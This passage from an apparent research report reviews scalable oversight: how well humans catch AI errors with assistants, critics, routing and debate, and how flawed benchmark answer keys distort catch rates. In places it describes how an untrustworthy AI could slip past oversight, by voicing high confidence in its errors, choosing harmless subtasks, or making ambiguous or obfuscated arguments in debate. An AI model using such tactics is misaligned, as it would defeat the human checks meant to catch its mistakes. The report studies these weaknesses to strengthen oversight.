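These results also give a rough catch rate of 38%. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. But they also ended up with the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, so they lost more right answers than they gained. The 38% also overstates how often people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the chat, leaving nothing to catch. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining several of its replies.

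People who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. But they also moved less towards the model's answer overall, and the study found no significant sign that they became more selective about when to follow it. The arguments may have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### A larger body of evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content. Combining the two usually lowered performance when the AI was better alone and raised it when the people were. The average disadvantage was no longer clear in studies from 2022 and 2023.

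This is a demanding comparison. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the chat raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71% overall, but the combination still counts as a failure because the model alone scored 75%. It is the right comparison for deciding whether a human check adds anything to an AI that already beats people, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people caught.

### Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure

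If people lower the AI's accuracy when they check everything, a developer could ask them to judge only the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. This is called *routing*, and it usually relies on the AI's confidence.

Using human judgment only when the AI was less confident worked fairly well in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave the same verdict. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people otherwise, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

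However, nobody checks the mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The fact-checker was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but the 280 sentences that people judged included only about 111 of these, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. An AI that chooses its errors could make this worse by expressing high confidence in them.

Routing helped even less on the more varied questions that Xu and colleagues used, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Their study had almost no chance of distinguishing such a small gain from luck. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router could have got at most about 78% right. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors, and on the three sets of questions about deception it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

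Shi and colleagues found a larger potential gain but were no more successful at achieving it. In their data, always choosing the right source, whether the people or the AI, would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Claude Sonnet alone to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure and type of help, each with several routing rules. Even with the rule that did best on the test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was higher.

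### Showing people possible answers

An assistant can suggest answers to people instead of taking cases away from them. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. People often settled on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

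Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three suggestions in random order and hiding the AI's confidence, but it didn't seem to work. On questions Claude Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups of three had been right 36.7% of the time, but groups with the suggestions were right 20.6% of the time. On questions Sonnet got right, the suggestions raised accuracy by 7.3 points. In a set of questions about AI deception, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion picked the right one.

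People's overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the difference in how many errors people corrected. The study doesn't prove that the suggestions caused people to correct fewer errors.

### Splitting a question into parts

An AI can also break a hard question into easier ones, answer those it is sure about, and leave the rest to people. Xu and colleagues found that, on questions where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on FACTS Search, but lowered it by almost 42 on GPQA. These changes come from 30 questions or fewer per set, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

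Splitting failed on all three deception sets because none of the AI's subtasks covered whether the assistant in the chat was behaving suspiciously. Given a chat about gardening, for example, the AI produced subtasks about gardening. People who answered every subtask correctly could therefore still miss the deception. This method assumes that the AI understands what the reviewer needs to find out, and an untrustworthy AI could deliberately choose harmless subtasks.

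The AI may also leave people with little to do. Shi and colleagues used a similar method with Gemini, which had already filled in 96% of the parts on a set of questions about different cultures. People mostly reviewed its answers, the task they had needed help with. Across all the test sets, the share of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

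An assistant can find relevant sources and leave the judgement to the person. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the Google DeepMind project, Bridgers (2024) said her team was interested in this approach because an assistant can raise people's average accuracy but still make them less accurate than they would be with no help whenever it is wrong. The team therefore varied how much of the AI's work people saw.

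Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a different group of about 70 people for each. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help significantly improved accuracy on these sentences.

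| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly lower than with no help |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This makes sense, because a quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

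The overall benefit is less certain than it looks. With nine comparisons, one could easily appear significant by luck. Jain and colleagues then ran a larger round with the quotations, and the combined system of AI and people reached 91.3%. It had reached 89.3% in the first round with unaided people, but many of the people in the larger round had practised by then. In a later round, the system reached 90.3% with practised people and no help, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

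By that later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers could therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping them.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI that points out possible faults and leaves people to decide whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write such critiques in 2022. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues developed the idea at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a model that reviews code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

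Researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe each one, so that other contractors' critiques could be scored against a known bug. The contractors also rated critiques written by AI, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well.

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the best programmers could have beaten the models, but that these contractors were typical of the people who supplied OpenAI's training feedback.

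The critics also reported far more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than people working without it. For a given number of false reports, these teams found more real problems than the critics alone, so they were better at telling good code from bad, not just more willing to report problems.

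McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably directed people to some errors they would have missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Nobody had an independent standard for these answers either, so some reviewers may have believed a false complaint.

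In *ExCritique* (2026), people found more faulty AI explanations with an interactive critique tool than with a simpler one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether individual criticisms of research papers were correct, important and supported by evidence. Judging individual criticisms is a better test than comparing overall scores, because a human and an AI reviewer can give a paper the same score for different reasons.

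People who use a critic must notice when the critic is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI that evaluates videos of teaching. Experts caught 44% of the errors planted in its evaluations and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it overlooked something. Doctors also have difficulty noticing omissions in AI-drafted notes.

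The experts often noticed an error without acting on it. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Someone who used only the final ratings would lose most of the benefit of the errors the experts caught.

### Adding more reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bad outputs, and an organisation rejects an output if either of them objects. A bad output gets through only if both miss it. If m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, this happens at a rate of:

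m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Bad outputs that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.41 | 18% |
| 0.60 | 22% |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 30% |

The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each rejects 10% of good outputs independently, together they reject 19%.

The two middle values come from Shi and colleagues, who measured how strongly errors were correlated across their test sets. The correlation was 0.41 between groups of people and an AI, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. These figures cover all kinds of wrong answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often two reviewers miss the same bad output. Still, they suggest that a person is a better second reviewer for an AI than another AI of about the same accuracy as that person.

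There is less direct evidence on how often two people miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between people's verdicts on programs, but some of that agreement comes from correct verdicts. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives a better hint. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, so a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if their errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard. The actual majority verdicts, based on five or six votes on average, were right only 80.6% of the time.

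Majority voting can also fail to improve accuracy. On the SHADE-Arena logs, where an AI agent may have sabotaged office work, Xu and colleagues found that individual reviewers were right 43.8% of the time and majorities of three were right 42.2% of the time.

### When reviewers share an assistant

Giving every reviewer the same AI assistant can make their errors more alike. Results from Bowman and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether people can check what the assistant tells them. On MMLU, combining four people's votes raised accuracy by 8.8 points when they worked alone, but only 2.6 points when they had all chatted with the model. We would expect this if people who didn't know an answer accepted the same wrong one from the model.

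On QuALITY, by contrast, voting added 9.2 points when people used the model and only 1.4 when they didn't. People there often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, so they could notice some of its errors. Four people per task are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence misleads people less than verdicts do.

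*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example in which four people judged a research paper from the same AI-written critique and scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may only mean that everyone who used the critique read the same list of faults, not that their judgments were more reliable. One of them consulted the paper itself and warned that the critique might be biased.

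Reviewers could avoid some of this by recording their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach on cases where the AI is confidently wrong, because routing cases by confidence can keep those errors from reaching human reviewers.

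## Does hearing two AIs argue help a human judge find the truth?

People judge more accurately after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides than after hearing one AI that may be arguing for either side. The evidence is strongest when the AIs can quote from a text that the judge can't read. But no trial with human judges has shown that debate works better than questioning an AI that chooses its own answer. Some false arguments may be too complicated for any opponent to refute.

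### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. In the simplest version, a judge gets a question with two possible answers. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, responding to each other over several rounds, and then the judge picks one. If developers use debate for training, they reward each AI according to the verdict. In the version that Bowman (2023) describes in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, if the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the AI that argued for it gets a small reward and the other AI gets a small penalty.

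Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A judge who would miss a flaw alone may recognise it once the opposing AI points it out. An AI that makes false claims should therefore tend to lose, and training should teach it to stop making them. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can tell that it is one.

In an invented example, two AIs argue about why the captain in a science fiction story turned his ship back. Both have read the story, but the judge hasn't. The first AI says he was short of fuel and quotes the line "The gauge stood at a quarter." Software confirms that the quotation is genuine, so the judge is inclined to agree. The second AI says the captain was hiding a discovery and quotes the next line, "It had been broken since Mars." The first AI replies that the captain didn't know about the fault. The second then quotes a passage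 in which he jokes about the dead gauge. The judge now has good reason to doubt the fuel answer after reading only three short extracts.

If the judge could have talked only to the first AI, they would have had to think of asking whether the gauge worked. In this arrangement, which researchers call *consultancy*, one AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge.

### Trials with human judges

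The earliest trials found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments written by people who knew a long passage, one for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who hadn't read the full passage choose between the answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by largely the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

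Later trials allowed more rounds and compared debate with consultancy. In all of them, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, and also tested GPT-4. The debaters were AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

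| Trial | Who argued | What the judge could see | Accuracy without arguments | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Arguments and verified quotations from a hidden story | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same | about 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The same | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Arguments with citations, on claims about COVID-19 | 63% (debate), 61% (consultancy) | 70% | 60% |
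| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments about little-known science and technology | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

#### Hidden stories

The trial with human debaters suggests that an opponent helps because they have good reason to present evidence that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Judges saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate, yet their accuracy came fairly close to the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimate as the ceiling. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

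Judges still got some debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply, which might partly explain why the one-round trial in 2022 failed. The sample was small, with only about 25 wrong verdicts each for debate and consultancy. The researchers introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over time, so debate's ten-point advantage is less certain than it would be in a fully randomised trial.

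Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, apparently because GPT-4 was bad as both a debater and a consultant. It kept repeating quotations that the judge had already seen, and it lied so unconvincingly that judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers it defended as a consultant. Current models probably lie more convincingly, since AI models have since out-persuaded elite human debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

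Khan and colleagues had a stronger model write 16 versions of each argument and another model choose the most persuasive. They found a ten-point advantage for debate with human judges. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is the best reason to hope that debate will keep working as AI improves, because extra skill seemed to help the honest side more than the dishonest one. But the models had already been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, and a model trained to deceive might benefit more from extra skill.

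The truth doesn't seem to have much of an advantage when an AI argues without an opponent. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, where people talked to a single AI, false arguments did relatively worse only with people who were already confident in the truth. Judges in a debate about a story hidden from them start out unsure, so an honest debater needs evidence to convince them.

Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Debates about mathematics or medicine would need some other evidence that the judge can trust, such as calculations or published data.

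#### Debates about facts

People already have beliefs about most real questions. Rahman and colleagues asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, it was only 5 points higher, and the difference was not significant.

Much of debate's advantage came from helping judges keep right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. A consultant who argued against a judge's correct belief was often persuasive, and no one argued the other side.

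Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited judges so that about half held a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose by 16 points after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. However, the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, because the groups were small (about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, judging by the percentages). The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

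Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help further, which is another reason to collect independent verdicts first.

#### Leaving a question undecided

If neither side has given fully satisfactory evidence, Bowman wants judges to remain undecided, even if one side argued much better than the other. This leaves some questions unanswered to make the remaining answers more reliable.

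Keeping only the verdicts that judges were confident in worked well when they could rely on quotations. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of these. The method worked less well on unfamiliar science and technology. Carro and colleagues found that judges were at least 85% confident in 28% of their verdicts, and just 75% of those were right. According to Bowman, even after months of practice on stories hidden from them, judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

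### The choice of baseline

All of these comparisons depend on how often the consultant is wrong. The results from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. People ended up with the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for it, and in 37% of those where the consultant argued against it. The second figure is a catch rate. If the consultant is right on a share a of the questions, people's accuracy is:

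accuracy = a × 84% + (1 − a) × 37%

| How often the consultant is right | People who judge as they did in the trial | People who accept every answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

People judge more accurately with a debate than with a consultant that is right half the time, but only as accurately as with one that is right 70% of the time. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, people would do much better to accept everything it tells them than to hold a debate. The 70% estimate assumes that people respond to a more reliable consultant as they did to the one that was right half the time. They would probably trust it more, which would raise their accuracy further but mean they caught a smaller share of its wrong answers.

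Michael and colleagues intended their consultant, which is wrong half the time, as a worst case of what RLHF could produce, in which training has taught an AI to argue convincingly for falsehoods. This error rate also prevents judges from scoring well by simply deferring to the consultant, and gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones. If the worry is an AI that deliberately misleads people, how well judges do when it argues for a wrong answer matters more than their overall accuracy.

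But a developer deciding whether to adopt debate needs to compare it with current practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. In everyday use, the model chooses which answer to defend, which researchers call *open consultancy*. This is much harder for debate to outperform than consultancy with an assigned answer, because a good model usually picks the right answer.

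Recchia and colleagues knew of no publicly reported method of scalable oversight that had beaten open consultancy in a test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Debate still seems not to have done so. The more recent trial by Carro and colleagues also assigned the consultant an answer rather than letting it choose. The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closest to a test, but it had only one round of arguments, so it is weak evidence about a full debate.

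#### Results with AI judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with open consultancy, in which a single AI picks an answer and argues for it. The judges were AI models, so the results may not apply to people. An AI judge was equally convinced by the consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second AI had to oppose the answer the first had picked, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Overall accuracy may understate how much this helps oversight, since the point of a check is to catch errors.

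The same study found that debate made the judge more accurate than when answering alone if the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. On most of the study's other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped little or not at all.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on programming and logic problems where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI defended its own answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, the judge was more accurate with the critic than with open consultancy. It accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones.

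The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to show that this holds generally. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique was about as useful as a full debate and took less computation. If the same is true of human judges, a single AI critique might give them most of the benefit of a debate.

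### Ambiguous and obfuscated arguments

The trials with hidden stories gave the honest side an advantage, because a short quotation could often expose a lie. Barnes and Christiano found harder cases in debates between people at OpenAI. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments with flaws that were very hard to find.

Suppose the debater in the invented example says the captain turned back because he had "lost power". If the opponent shows that the engines worked, the debater can say it meant power over the crew, and if the opponent shows that the crew obeyed the captain, the debater can say it meant the engines. The judge may never notice the switch, especially in a long debate.

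Barnes and Christiano proposed *cross-examination* to prevent this. The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, such as right after it said "lost power". That copy doesn't know how the debate will develop, so it can't choose whichever meaning turns out to be convenient later. The judge can then see whether its answer contradicts what the debater says now. Researchers can only approximate cross-examination in trials with human debaters, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination.

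Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines these as arguments with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Since the debater making the argument doesn't know where the flaw is, questioning an earlier copy of that debater wouldn't reveal it.

Obfuscated arguments matter most in the kind of debate the method's inventors ultimately had in mind, where the full argument is too long for a person to read. In such a debate, the debaters repeatedly break the question into smaller parts, pursuing only one disputed part each time, and the judge decides only the last small point. In the trials described above, judges read a short debate from beginning to end.

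Suppose an AI presents a 100-step proof in which every step looks right but one is wrong. Its opponent has good evidence that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If the opponent disputes a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the step is sound, in which case a judge who checks only that step will side with the false proof.

Letting the opponent win by saying "there is an error somewhere" would not help, because it could say the same about a correct proof, and the judge cannot tell a correct proof from an obfuscated one. More capable debaters may not solve this either. They might find more flaws, but they could also construct longer arguments with flaws that are even harder to find.

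### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as a solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover can then challenge an estimate it considers wrong, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

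The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it can win without finding the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. The prover has then failed to establish its conclusion, even though the estimator hasn't identified a wrong step. To win, the prover would have to show that the estimates are too low, which is difficult if it can't tell the flawed step from the sound ones. Buhl and colleagues explain that the aim is to design the reward so that a prover loses if it makes an obfuscated argument, whereas in an ordinary debate it could at least force a draw.

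But an honest proof with 100 sound steps would also lose under the same estimates. If the estimator gave each step a 99.9% chance of being correct instead of 99%, the chance that all 100 were correct would rise from 37% to 90%. The outcome would depend on tiny differences in probability that neither the AIs nor the judge could reliably assess.

Prover-estimator debate therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities make little difference to the answer. Long chains in which every step must hold often fail this condition, but an argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence can meet it. For example, suppose a conclusion holds if at least three of five independent claims are true. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 99.1% chance. Lowering each estimate to 89% only reduces this to 98.9%.

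According to Buhl and colleagues, the method gives no answer when the stability condition fails. That is safer than giving a false answer, but the method would be useless if most important questions were unstable. Nobody knows how common unstable questions are in fields such as AI research, where a conclusion may depend on a long series of experiments and assumptions.

The guarantee is also theoretical. It requires that training leads both AIs to play close to their best strategies, and that human verdicts at the end of the debate are good enough. UK AISI says nobody has tested prover-estimator debate in practice, and proposes trials with human participants. It also suggests experiments to measure how much small changes in what people are given affect the outcome.

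## How can a reviewer's reliability be measured?

To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, researchers need an independent way to know which outputs are bad. They can plant errors, ask experts with more time or knowledge, run automatic tests, or wait to see what happens. None of these methods is fully reliable, and even a respected answer key can contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test for AI systems, but Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

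### Where the ground truth comes from

Planting errors gives researchers the most control. They take work they believe is sound, insert a fault into some of it, leave the rest alone, and count both misses and false alarms. But this measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault they thought to plant. The supposedly sound work may also contain a fault that nobody noticed, and a reviewer who finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm.

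Better-resourced experts can judge real outputs, including errors that nobody would have thought to plant. But they are expensive, and the answer they are checking can sway them. To limit this influence, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a 2026 audit of two sets of physics problems, required experts to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Only one expert examined each problem, however, and experts could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. If a tool misled an expert, the corrected answer key could contain a mistake that AI systems also make.

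Automatic tests cost little to run and apply the same standard every time. They suit code and formal proofs, but they can't detect faults their authors didn't plan for.

Outcomes are often what people care about most, but they arrive late and reveal a reviewer's misses much better than false alarms. If a doctor rejects an AI's treatment plan, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. A bad outcome also doesn't prove the output was bad, since a patient can get worse after the right treatment.

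Rechecking a random sample of accepted work can fill some of these gaps, but the sample must be large. In this report's first example, a validator accepted 870 outputs, of which 15 were bad. A random sample of 200 would contain only three or four of them on average.

### FindTheFlaws, a test with annotated errors

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five data sets of long solutions and arguments, some sound and some flawed. For most of the flawed ones, experts recorded where the error was or what was wrong. The sets differ in where the errors came from:

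- In medicine, AI models wrote solutions to exam questions that the researchers had selected to bring out errors. The mistakes were the models' own, and clinicians annotated them.
- In science, experts wrote flawed solutions to questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level test.
- In mathematics, AI models wrote both correct and flawed solutions.
- In programming, AI models argued for and against proposed programs, and experts annotated the arguments.
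- The fifth set covers law, surgery and Lojban, the invented language. Experts labelled AI-written solutions sentence by sentence.

When the researchers asked a model to insert a flaw, people reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it. Experts also marked which items were unambiguous enough to use, keeping 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 Lojban ones. In the sentence-by-sentence set, the researchers kept a sentence only if most annotators labelled it correct or most labelled it flawed. This filtering makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the borderline cases that reviewers meet in real work.

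The tests had two parts. The first was to say whether a solution was correct or flawed, and the second was to identify the flaw. An AI model then judged whether the answer described the same problem as the expert's note. Recchia and colleagues mainly tested AI models, but they also report how human experts did on several sets:

| Material | Flawed items | Share in which human experts identified the recorded flaw |
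|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions (one clinician) | 160 | 34.4% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 633 | 59.6% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 314 | 26.4% |
| Sentences about law | 196 | 58.7% |
| Sentences about Lojban (one expert) | 98 | 86.7% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 39 | 84.6% |

The best AI model identified 80.4% of the medical flaws, while the clinician identified 34.4%. Recchia and colleagues point out that several clinicians together might have done better than one. But only one model came close to the human expert on Lojban. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

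People found it especially hard to notice bad reasoning that led to a correct conclusion. This matters for checking research, because a reviewer who already believes a paper's conclusion has little reason to question the reasoning behind it.

#### Rejecting a flawed solution and finding the flaw

A reviewer can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to its flaw. This counts as a success in an ordinary catch rate, but a reviewer who was lucky or reacted to clumsy wording may not catch the same flaw next time. Asking reviewers what is wrong with the solutions they reject shows how many of their rejections are based on a real flaw.

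However, a reviewer may notice a flaw without naming it as recorded, because experts can describe the same problem differently or disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. To see how much this mattered, Recchia and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model, the correct and flawed versions of each solution, labelled as such. Its account of the first error matched the author's in 90.5% of the mathematics items but only 78.5% of the science items. Even a reviewer who saw every flaw might therefore score well below 100%.

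For the first part of the test, Recchia and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions that a reviewer accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The clinician scored 0.548 on the medical set, where accepting everything would have scored 0.44. Several catch rates are consistent with the clinician's score, including 36% if they never rejected a correct solution and 57% if they rejected a fifth of the correct ones.

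F1 scores are also hard to compare between sets. The three clinicians who judged sentences about surgery scored far higher, at 0.940, but accepting every sentence would have scored 0.87 because most were correct. Separate catch and false alarm rates would be easier to interpret.

### When the answer key is wrong

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. In its June revision, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

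Automatic tests can be just as unreliable. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, each with tests that decide whether a proposed fix works. People screened the problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working code.

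OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models did badly on them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But the 138 make up 27.6% of the set, so the flaws found in them alone affect about 16% of the full set.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI later audited it and withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some tasks were too strict, and others were vague or misleading.

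These audits show that human vetting can leave many errors behind. They alone can't measure what share of errors the original human checkers caught, because they count only the faulty problems that got through.

#### How a wrong key distorts the catch rate

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 outputs, catching 90 of the 100 bad ones and rejecting 5% of the good ones. If the answer key wrongly lists 100 of the good outputs as bad, the reviewer will reject only about five of those, so the researchers will count 95 rejections among 200 supposedly bad outputs. They will report a catch rate of 47.5%, when the true figure is 90%.

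More generally, let v be the share of the key's "bad" labels that are right, H the true catch rate and F the rate at which the reviewer rejects the mislabelled good outputs. Then:

measured catch rate = v × H + (1 − v) × F

The distortion gets worse when real errors are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were bad and the key still mislabelled 100 good ones, the measured catch rate would be about 13%.

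An answer key can also list bad outputs as good, which can make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 bad outputs have obvious errors and 20 have subtle ones, and a reviewer catches all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. If the key lists the 20 subtle cases as good, the reviewer's measured catch rate is 100%, but the true rate is 80%. A reviewer who caught all 100 would seem to have raised 20 false alarms.

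A faulty answer key may distort comparisons between reviewers less than it distorts their individual rates. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog, correcting the benchmark's problems raised all the AI models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. Comparisons would still be unreliable if one reviewer shared the key's mistakes and another didn't.

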